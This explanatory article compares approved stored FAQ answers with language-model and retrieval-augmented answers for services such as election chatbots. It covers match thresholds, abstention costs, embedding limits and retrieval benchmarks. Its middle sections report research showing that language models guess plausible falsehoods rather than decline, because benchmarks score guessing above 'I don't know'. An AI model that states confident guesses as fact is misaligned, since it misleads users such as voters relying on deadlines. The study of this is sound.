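# Stored FAQ answers and generated answers: when returning a matched answer is safer

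## How stored answers and generated answers are produced

A question-answering system takes a question in everyday language and returns an answer as text or speech. Election offices, banks and libraries use such systems, mostly as chatbots, to pass on information they already hold. The systems differ in where the wording of their answers comes from. People write and approve a *stored answer* before anyone asks the question, and the system returns it unchanged. A language model composes the wording of a *generated answer* when the question arrives. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

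Stored answers came before generated ones. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that looked for keywords in what the user typed and replied from a script. The paper calls such systems "answer-closed" because they can only return what somebody wrote or configured beforehand. Microsoft will end support for Custom question answering, its service for building stored-answer systems, on 31 March 2029, and it directs new projects to generative models.

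The question "Can I register to vote if I moved last month?" illustrates how the designs behave. This example and all its rules, wordings and scores below are invented. In its imaginary state, a voter who has moved must register again at the new address at least 30 days before the election.

### From an approved list to a returned answer

A stored-answer system starts with a list of question-answer pairs. In *SafeChat*, Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) describe a framework for building such systems. They used it to build an election chatbot for South Carolina, which they tried out on users before the 2024 US elections. The chatbot has 41 pairs, with answers of about 71 words on average. Of these pairs, 23 came from the state election commission's website in September 2024, and 11 came from Vote411, a site run by the League of Women Voters. The developers also kept seven older pairs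 that the commission's update lacked. Each pair sits in a spreadsheet row with a column for its source, so the chatbot can show an answer's *provenance*, the record of where it came from.

Where no official list exists, someone has to write one. For a chatbot on civil rights archives, Aydin and colleagues had three history graduate students independently answer each open-ended question. A historian merged the three replies, and a different expert scored the result for accuracy, comprehensiveness and readability. Such lists stay small because each answer takes so much labour.

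People rarely word a question the way the FAQ list does, so developers add alternative phrasings. *On Safe and Usable Chatbots for Promoting Voter Participation* (Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the election chatbot, in which a paraphrasing model produced three variants of every official question. This turned South Carolina's 30 questions of that year into 120 phrasings. SafeChat also gives each question a short label, called an "intent", made from up to five of its most informative words. A classifier trained on the phrasings then assigns one of these labels to each incoming message.

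Many systems compare the texts themselves using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a piece of text, so that related texts get similar lists. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, says that the company's small embedding model produces lists of 1,536 numbers, and recommends comparing them by *cosine similarity*. This treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in almost the same direction and give 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and give 0.

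Comparing whole sentences by their embeddings became practical only fairly recently. Older models had to process every pair of sentences together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million computations and 65 hours. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) cut that to about five seconds with a model whose sentence embeddings a computer can compare directly.

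The system now has to decide whether the user's question asks the same thing as a stored one. A positive decision is a *match*. Srivastava and colleagues define the rule formally. Let u be the user's message, let (qᵢ, aᵢ) be a stored question with its answer, let δ be a measure of distance between two texts, and let ε be the largest distance the designer will accept. The system may return aᵢ only if

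δ(u, qᵢ) ≤ ε.

If distance is one minus similarity, then ε = 0.2 amounts to a *match threshold* of 0.8: below that score the system returns no stored answer. (The definition also allows aᵢ to be the result of a fixed function call, such as a lookup of today's temperature, so a few "stored" answers can change from day to day.)

The rule compares the user's message only with the stored question. It does not check whether aᵢ is true, and it accounts for whether aᵢ helps this particular user only by assuming that two nearby questions have the same answer. When that assumption fails, the result is a *mismatch*, a stored answer returned to a question it does not answer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the chatbot's language understanding, which they describe as a black box. They describe its responses as a white box, since anyone can trace them to a source.

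### Setting the match threshold

If no stored question is close enough to the user's, the system should decline to answer, perhaps offering a phone number or a link. Declining is called *abstention*, and the share of users' questions that the system answers is its *coverage*. Raising the threshold for a match reduces mismatches but also lowers coverage.

In practice, the threshold can be lax. According to the *confidence score* page in Microsoft's documentation for Custom question answering, an answer scoring above 0.70 is usually good and complete, one between 0.30 and 0.50 is related and answers part of the question, and one below 0.30 typically shares some words with the question but does not answer it. The page recommends a threshold of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the default is 0, so a system left at the default can return answers from the lowest range.

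Muppasani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their election chatbot responded only when it had recognised the question with high confidence. The later interface shows a score next to each answer, in green from 0.9 upwards, in orange from 0.7 and in red below that. It still displays low-scoring answers, with the red score as a warning, whereas a stricter system would abstain.

SafeChat's designer can list questions that the chatbot should deflect, such as "Whom should I vote for?". The software then picks among a plain refusal, a joke and a suggested alternative question, with probabilities that the designer sets.

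How should a developer choose the number? *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) tunes it on pairs of questions already labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates, and settles on the cosine similarity with the best F1 score, which came out at 0.80. The F1 score is

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the duplicates that pass the threshold, FP the non-duplicates that pass, and FN the duplicates that fall short. The formula charges the same price for a wrong match as for a missed one. That suits some services and not others. If a wrong match costs somebody a vote and a missed match costs a phone call, the threshold with the best F1 is too low.

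A developer also cannot copy the similarity threshold from someone else's system. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which matches program code rather than questions, reports that a score of 0.71 indicates a strong match with one small embedding model. Another model gives most unrelated pairs about 0.85, and a match of the same quality needs a score of roughly 0.92. A developer who switched from the first model to the second and kept a threshold of 0.80 would unknowingly accept most unrelated pairs.

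Suppose the list contains "I have a new address. Do I have to register again?", and this question scores 0.86 as a match for the one asked by the voter who moved. The score is above the threshold of 0.80, so the system returns the approved text, as intended: "Yes. Register at your new address at least 30 days before the election." A link to the election office's page appears underneath.

Now suppose that entry is missing. The closest stored question is "Can I register to vote if I turned 18 last month?", which shares nearly every word with the user's question and scores 0.88. The user reads, "Yes. Anyone who is 18 by election day can register." The statement is official and true, and its "Yes" looks like a reply, but the user learns nothing about the new address or the deadline. A threshold of 0.90 would have stopped this answer, but also the good one at 0.86.

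Microsoft's *best practices* page warns of the same problem with a less troubling pair of questions, "where is the parking location" and "where is the ATM location". Because the two share most of their words, many user questions will score about equally on both, so the page advises rewriting the pair to be more distinct. It also suggests storing a user's phrasing as an alternate question if it failed to bring up the right answer. Both remedies change the stored questions rather than the threshold, which is sensible because when the wrong question outscores the right one, any threshold that admits the right one also admits the wrong one.

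Returning stored text unchanged keeps out invented wording. Only the match threshold keeps out unrelated content.

### Answers from a model's training alone

A language model can answer without a list of stored answers or any documents. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, given the question and the words it has written so far, picks one, and repeats. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the words of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), none of which refers to a source.

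Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, call this the "closed-book" setting. They give the example of asking a model for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's school desegregation case. The case is famous, so a model can produce the year from its training. The training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, but the model can still produce a realistic-looking year.

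A stored-answer system has a built-in way to return no match, which happens when every score falls below the threshold. Word-by-word generation has no equivalent, since there is always a next word. A model can abstain only by generating a refusal, and whether it does so depends on its training and instructions. The election chatbot's interface reflects this difference. It also offers answers from a language model called Mixtral for comparison, and labels them "Unknown" in place of a score.

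Developers can give a model more knowledge of a subject by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on chosen texts. The model's internal numbers then store the knowledge without a record of where it came from. In a demonstration by Aydin and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on the archive gave an exact answer without citing a source, while the stored-answer version gave an expert-vetted answer with citations.

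A model working from training alone might give a useful and correct answer to the question about the move: "Yes. You will probably need to register again at your new address, so check the deadline with your election office." It might also write, "Yes, as long as you register at least 15 days before the election." The second answer looks just like a correct one, but the imaginary state's deadline is 30 days. A voter who relies on it and registers 20 days before the election will be too late.

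### Retrieval-augmented generation

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, first finds relevant documents and then has a language model write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it to get around two weaknesses of models that work from training alone: nobody can easily update what such a model has learned, and nobody can easily see where an answer came from. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, computed an embedding for each, and had a retriever pick the few passages closest to the question. The model then received the question and a passage together. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

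p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

with the sum running over the retrieved passages z. The factor p(z | x) is the retriever's estimate that a passage is the right one to use, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes y with that passage in front of it. Developers can bring the system up to date by replacing the passages, with no retraining.

In the typical pipeline that *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes, software places the retrieved passages in the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. Magesh and colleagues call this "open-book" answering. The name fits because the model still writes the answer itself, like a student writing an essay with the book open.

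People often confuse stored-answer systems with RAG systems because both retrieve text, and both may use embeddings to do it. A stored-answer system retrieves the answer itself, while a RAG system retrieves passages and gives them to a language model, which composes the answer word by word, by the same procedure it would use with no documents. Lewis and colleagues found that their RAG system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in a standard test set for which none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, and for many purposes it is, but a system that can give correct answers that aren't in the passages can also give wrong ones that aren't there.

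Errors can occur at either step. The retriever may return passages that resemble the question but aren't relevant to it, and a retriever that always returns the highest-scoring passages will return some even when none is useful. The model may also make mistakes when it has the right passage. *RAG-TESTER* lists ignoring the evidence, misreading it, leaving out important details and adding unsupported information. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the additions as typically a date, a figure or a causal link in an otherwise sound answer, written no differently from the rest. Supplying documents makes such additions less common but does not eliminate them.

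For the voter, a RAG system might retrieve the election office's paragraph on changes of address and write, "Yes. Since you moved last month, you need to register again at your new address, at least 30 days before the election." This is arguably better than the stored answer because it responds to what the user said. In the typical failure, the system retrieves the same paragraph and writes the same answer, but adds, "If you miss the deadline, you can register at your polling place on election day." The paragraph contains no such rule, but the link under the answer opens the correct page, which makes the extra sentence look official.

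### Approved, grounded, true and relevant

An answer is *approved* if an authorized person accepted its wording in advance. It is *grounded* if the supplied documents support it, *true* if it agrees with the facts, and *relevant* if it addresses what the user asked. These properties do not always occur together.

To distinguish them, suppose the imaginary legislature moves the deadline from 30 to 45 days, but the stored list and the election office's old web page stay the same. The voter who moved could then get the following four answers.

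| Answer | Approved | Grounded | True | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: "Register at your new address at least 30 days before" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stored: "Anyone who is 18 by election day can register" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RAG, from the old page: "at least 30 days before" | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model alone, trained on news of the change: "at least 45 days before" | no | no | yes | yes |

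An answer can also be approved without being grounded in the archive's documents. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that they had little control over which sources their experts used, so an expert-written answer may not agree with those documents.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a user who asks who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage would be faithful but wrong. Giving the newer name may be right, but the passage does not support it.

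A response can keep strictly to a document and still not answer the user's request. The document-based test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for language models, therefore checks the response against both the document and the request.

The word *hallucination* blurs these distinctions. It can mean a statement in a generated answer that is false, or one that the model's sources do not support, and writers often do not specify which they mean. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes output that contradicts the source from output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A summary contradicts its source if it dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article does not mention China, the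 addition is unsupported but may well be true. Magesh and colleagues use a broader definition suited to lawyers. They count a response as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely claims that a source supports a statement, so a correct point of law with the wrong case cited for it also counts.

A vendor's promise of "no hallucinations" can mean different things. Under the narrowest reading, it means only that some document supports each statement, so a voter could still receive last year's deadline. Huang concludes from published comparisons that researchers have to measure faithfulness to the source, factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately. Coverage matters because a system could avoid false statements by declining every question.

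## What theory says about errors and about declining to answer

Anyone comparing a stored-answer system with a *generator* (short for a system that returns generated answers) has to weigh wrong answers against missing ones.

### When to answer and when to decline

Let a right answer cost the user nothing, a wrong answer cost w, and no answer cost n. For the voter who moved, n might be a phone call to the election office and w a lost vote. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)·w on average, while declining costs n. Answering is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)·w < n, which is the same as

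p > 1 − n/w.

If a wrong answer is twice as bad as no answer, the system should answer whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the probability of being right needs to be above 90%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, above 99%. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, the system should always answer.

The rule comes from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns weights to the consequences of each decision in advance, and the machine minimises the expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the version in which rejection has its own loss to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the modern notation of *Regression with Cost-based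 Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and *Chow's rule* is to reject whenever the most probable option has probability 1 − c or less. Setting c = n/w gives the rule above.

Chow's rule requires knowing p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed full knowledge of the probabilities, which designers of real systems usually lack. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. For an FAQ, that would mean different match thresholds for different stored entries.

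A cosine similarity of 0.86 doesn't mean an answer has an 86% chance of being right, but the developer doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that it only matters whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A developer with enough labelled user questions can look for the similarity score at which answers become right often enough. The answers scoring *just above* that point have to meet the standard, not only the average of all the answers above it, because a large number of easy matches can hide a band of bad ones.

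### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 users each ask both kinds of system the same question (all numbers here are invented). The stored-answer system answers 600 questions, 24 of them wrongly, and declines 400. The generator answers 950, 57 of them wrongly, and declines 50. So 4% of the stored answers are wrong, compared with 6% of the generated ones.

The total harm to users is 24w + 400n for the stored-answer system and 57w + 50n for the generator, where w is the harm from a wrong answer and n is the harm from no answer. These totals are equal when w is about 10.6 times n. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as none, the totals are 520n and 335n, and the generator is better. If it is twenty times as bad, they are 880n and 1,190n, and the stored answers are better.

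So the system with the lower error rate isn't necessarily the better choice. The generator gives 350 more answers but makes 33 more errors. Taken as a group, the extra answers are about 90.6% accurate (1 − 33/350), which is the threshold in Chow's rule when w/n is 10.6. Under that rule, the extra answers are worth giving if w/n is lower than 10.6.

If the generator improves until it makes only 19 errors, its total loss is 19w + 50n, which is less than 24w + 400n whatever w and n are. The generator is then the better choice whatever the stakes, and its advantage, 5w + 350n, grows as errors become more serious. On these numbers, the importance of voting is a reason to use the language model.

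That calculation treats every wrong answer as equally harmful. But a voter who asks about moving house and reads about turning 18 has a fair chance of noticing the error, whereas nothing in a fluent sentence with a false deadline shows that it is wrong. Suppose users notice three quarters of the mismatches and one quarter of the generated errors. Experiments would have to measure how often real users notice. A user who notices an error is in the same position as one who got no answer, so the harm from a noticed error is n. Of the 24 mismatches, 18 now have a harm of n and 6 have a harm of w.

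| Case | Stored answers cost | Generator costs | Stored answers are better if w/n is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 generated errors, none noticed | 24w + 400n | 57w + 50n | 10.6 |
| 19 generated errors, none noticed | 24w + 400n | 19w + 50n | never |
| 57 generated errors, some noticed | 6w + 418n | 42.75w + 64.25n | 9.6 |
| 19 generated errors, some noticed | 6w + 418n | 14.25w + 54.75n | 44 |

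If the generator makes 57 errors, accounting for the errors users notice hardly changes the comparison. The generator already had many more errors than the stored answers, and its excess of harmful errors rises only from 33 to 36.75. If it makes 19 errors, the result can change. The generator then makes fewer errors than the stored answers, but users miss more of them, about 14 against 6, so stored answers become the better choice once a wrong answer is more than 44 times as bad as no answer. To be the better choice however bad a wrong answer is, the generator would have to get down to 8 errors in 950 answers. When two systems make similar numbers of errors, the share that users catch can matter more than the number made.

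The costs w and n depend on the circumstances. On an ordinary weekday, a voter who gets no answer has to make a phone call, so n is small. On the evening before the deadline, with the office closed, that voter may lose the vote anyway, so n is nearly as large as w and even an unreliable answer is worth having. Both systems can also be adjusted to decline more or less often. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes plotting a system's accuracy against the share of cases it rejects as the cost of rejecting varies. A fair comparison would set each system to the point on its curve that is best for the service's own w and n.

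### Why language models guess

Language models can decline to answer, but often guess instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

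The theory starts with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The idea is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so the model will make errors wherever the two are hard to tell apart.

To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. Assume that the training data contain no errors at all. Now set up a classification task in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can do this job: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err for the probability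 that the model generates an error when it writes. Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the model gives some false text a probability above 1/|E|, so the classifier wrongly passes it. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, but the model generates it at least twice that often, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. In the second, the model gives some valid texts too little probability, so the classifier wrongly fails them. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model puts above the threshold and the total that the training data put there. If δ is small, the model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training data do. Valid texts below the threshold can receive at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

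A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities could improve the fit.

Facts with no pattern are the hardest to classify. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. *Calibrated Language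 Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had proved a simpler version that included neither questions nor the option of answering "I don't know".

Besides δ, the full bound subtracts two terms that "roughly" covered: 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Together they come to about one percentage point for a billion examples and about twelve for a million, so the theorem is useful mainly for very large training sets.

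Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in their training data. Kalai and colleagues name obituaries and town meeting notes as places where facts appear only once. Many facts in a local FAQ, such as one county's drop-off hours or one library's fees, are probably also rare in training data.

The bound holds for pretrained models. Later training can make a model less calibrated, and then the bound may no longer imply a meaningful minimum error rate. It doesn't imply one for a stored-answer system either. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program doesn't try to imitate the distribution of human language, so its δ is large, and it can answer very few questions.

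Their theory does not cover mismatches between the answer and what the user meant. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones, this does not count as an error, because the theory defines errors using only the question and the response.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. In the terms used above, such a benchmark makes w equal to n, and the threshold 1 − n/w is zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit,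 but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive, since it still scores better by guessing when it finds nothing useful.

They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but under the cost rule GPT-5-mini is better once a wrong answer is about 8% worse than no answer.

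As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 version prints 2 for the 75% target, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) This is Chow's rule again with n/w = 1 − t, and they cite him for it. The first break-even point in the worked example, 10.6, corresponds to a target of 90.6% and a penalty of 9.6. What they add is that the model gets to know the penalty before it answers.

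A February 2026 experiment tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. When the questions included a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty made the models more careful, but not nearly careful enough. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, and a model given the right FAQ page should do much better.

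### Replies to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that better grading cannot cure it. They argue that a transformer's probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than knowledge, so a trained "I don't know" is only another learned phrase. They propose an external checker, the "Licensing Oracle", which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails the check. In their experiments it prevented every false answer.

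They are right that a high probability doesn't guarantee truth. But the stronger claim, that a model has no basis for deciding when to decline, is hard to reconcile with the SimpleQA results. About 22% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were correct when it was instructed to make its best guess, compared with about 43% when it could decline freely. If its refusals had been unrelated to whether its answers would be correct, the figure should have stayed near 22%, so a model does have some basis for declining, though a weak one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

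The Licensing Oracle's guarantee covers only the facts that someone has put into its store, so it is limited in much the same way as an approved list of answers.

Others hold that some hallucination is unavoidable whatever the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable truth on every possible input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that bad grading makes it more frequent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

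These positions conflict less than they seem to. No model can be right about everything, but any model can avoid being wrong if it declines often enough. Declining reduces its coverage, just as it does for a stored-answer system. None of the arguments predicts whether a particular generator will make 57 errors or 19.

### Limits of matching by a single embedding

Theory also sets limits on the matching step. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study search systems that represent each text by one embedding, as many FAQ systems do. They ask whether, for every possible group of k documents, some query could bring up exactly that group. Let there be m documents and d numbers in each embedding, and require every document in the group to outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. Then

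d ≥ ln C(m, k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(m, k) is the number of possible groups. The reason is geometric. Two different groups need two queries that point in clearly different directions, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many.

For web search, with billions of pages and large groups, the required d can exceed what anyone uses. But an FAQ has a few hundred entries, and the user usually wants only one. With 300 entries, k = 1 and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 3 dimensions, and the small OpenAI model described earlier has 1,536.

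This is only a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also looked for the practical limit in the best possible case. They had an optimiser adjust the vectors freely to fit the correct answers, without a language model. The curve they fitted to the results implies that about 33 dimensions are enough to retrieve every possible pair from 300 entries. Extended much further, the curve puts the limit for 512 dimensions at around 500,000 documents.

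In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) cite an older theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to separate the k relevant items from the rest, though the margin may be very small. For a single relevant entry, that means three dimensions. They also prove that the dimension needed for nearly the largest possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. So the number of dimensions is no obstacle for an FAQ.

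Yet real embedding models failed on a far smaller collection. For a test called LIMIT, Weller and colleagues wrote short profiles of invented people ("Jon likes apples") and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct profiles. In a version with 46 profiles, the best embedding model placed less than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. Too few dimensions cannot explain this failure, because freely placed vectors can solve that version in 12 dimensions and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096.

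Later work focuses on learning instead. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that embedding models often do far worse than the geometry of the documents allows, on realistic tests as well. Models can also mix up which attribute belongs to which object, as if "a red cube and a blue ball" meant the same as "a blue cube and a red ball". *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) similarly finds that no limit on dimension explains this confusion at the sizes in use.

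Each profile in LIMIT is a list of unrelated likes, whereas a stored FAQ question normally has one subject, so LIMIT's low scores are a poor guide to how an election chatbot would perform. But the kind of failure is still relevant. In the earlier example, "Can I register if I turned 18 last month?" outscored the right question because of where the model placed the two sentences, and longer embeddings alone would not fix that. If models also mix up attributes in short questions, a bank should expect trouble telling apart "How do I move money from savings to checking?" and its reverse.

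Questions that combine conditions may need a richer representation than a single embedding. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct collections for which single embeddings must grow exponentially, while a method with several vectors per text needs only polynomial growth. On their benchmark, further training barely helped the single-vector models but substantially improved the multi-vector ones. Keyword search scored almost perfectly on LIMIT, but its score fell by almost 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small version's profiles with synonyms. This is a serious weakness in a service whose users seldom know the official term.

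If the list of stored answers is short, a language model could also read the whole list each time a question arrives. It would only have to pick an entry, and the user would still get the approved text. Weller and colleagues gave all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single prompt, and it matched every question correctly. The 41 answers in South Carolina's election chatbot come to roughly 2,900 words, which is short enough for a language model to read with each question.

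## Tests of whether software finds the right stored answer

Early tests of FAQ retrieval used small collections, which make the right entry easier to find. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) compares five earlier datasets, drawn from sources such as Yahoo!, StackExchange and government FAQs, that generally hold fewer than 2,000 entries. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) built a harder test, *COUGH*, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It contains about 16,000 FAQ entries from 55 websites, including the World Health Organization's, and 1,236 queries that people had paraphrased. Annotators judged about 32 entries for each query. The best model scored 48.8% for precision at 5, meaning that on average fewer than half of the first five entries it returned were relevant.

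An election office with 41 stored answers has a far easier search than that, and the models have improved since 2020.

### Embedding models and language models as matchers

A developer can now match questions by comparing embeddings or by showing a language model the whole list. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten language models on 37 tasks. Six of these were retrieval tasks on subjects such as public health, finance and consumer contracts, with collections of 82 to 415 documents, about the size of an FAQ. The score was Recall@1. When each question has one relevant document, this is the share of questions for which that document ranked first. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 64.5% and the best embedding model 56.0%. Gemini won every retrieval task except the one on legal statutes.

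Neither figure is high enough for a bank, but the tasks involve finding a document that answers a question, which is harder than finding another question with the same meaning. The embedding models did better at sorting short texts into known categories, scoring 90.8% against the language models' 85.2%. They had labelled examples to compare each text with, while the language models had only the category names.

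In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave two systems requests covering 150 intents, the short labels that some chatbots use to look up a stored answer. RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, chose the right intent for 96.0% of the requests that had one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model given only the list of labels, did so for 89.2%. They then trained RoBERTa on only half of the intents. It scored 96.8% on that half and 0% on the other, because it could not output a label it had never seen. Claude scored about 94% on both. An FAQ changes whenever someone adds an entry, so handling new labels matters more in practice than a few points of accuracy on a fixed list.

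Language models cost more to run than embedding models, though the difference matters mainly to large services. El Assadi and colleagues spent $154 running Gemini on all 37 tasks, compared with $0.11 for a comparable embedding model. But Rodrigues and Vas found that matching with Claude Haiku cost 25 cents per 1,000 requests, with a typical wait of about one second.

Many systems combine the methods, using embeddings to produce a shortlist and a *reranker*, a model that reads the user's question and a candidate together, to put it in order. Adding a reranker can make the ranking worse. *Marcel* (2025) describes a university's student-support system whose FAQ retriever beat a mix of keyword and embedding search by 75% on mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the right answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. Adding a reranker cut the FAQ retriever's score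 by about 31%. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf reranker in a customer-service system was weak at putting the right FAQ first, and that fine-tuning it on business questions helped. Developers should test the retriever with and without a reranker on their service's own questions before assuming that the reranker helps.

### Recognising that no stored answer fits

All these scores apply to questions whose right answer is on the list. Often it isn't, and the system has to recognise this and decline to answer. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of this, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten areas such as banking and travel, and 1,200 *out-of-scope* queries that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Out-of-scope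 recall is the share of these 1,200 that a system recognises as out of scope; the rest get a reply to some other question.

The systems of 2019 were good at choosing the right intent but bad at recognising out-of-scope queries, which match none of the available intents. After training on 100 out-of-scope examples, BERT chose the right intent 96.9% of the time but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope queries. It recognised 52.3% when a probability threshold replaced those examples. Google's DialogFlow platform recognised 14.0% with the examples and 26.7% with a threshold. The best result was 66.0%, from the Rasa platform with 250 out-of-scope training examples.

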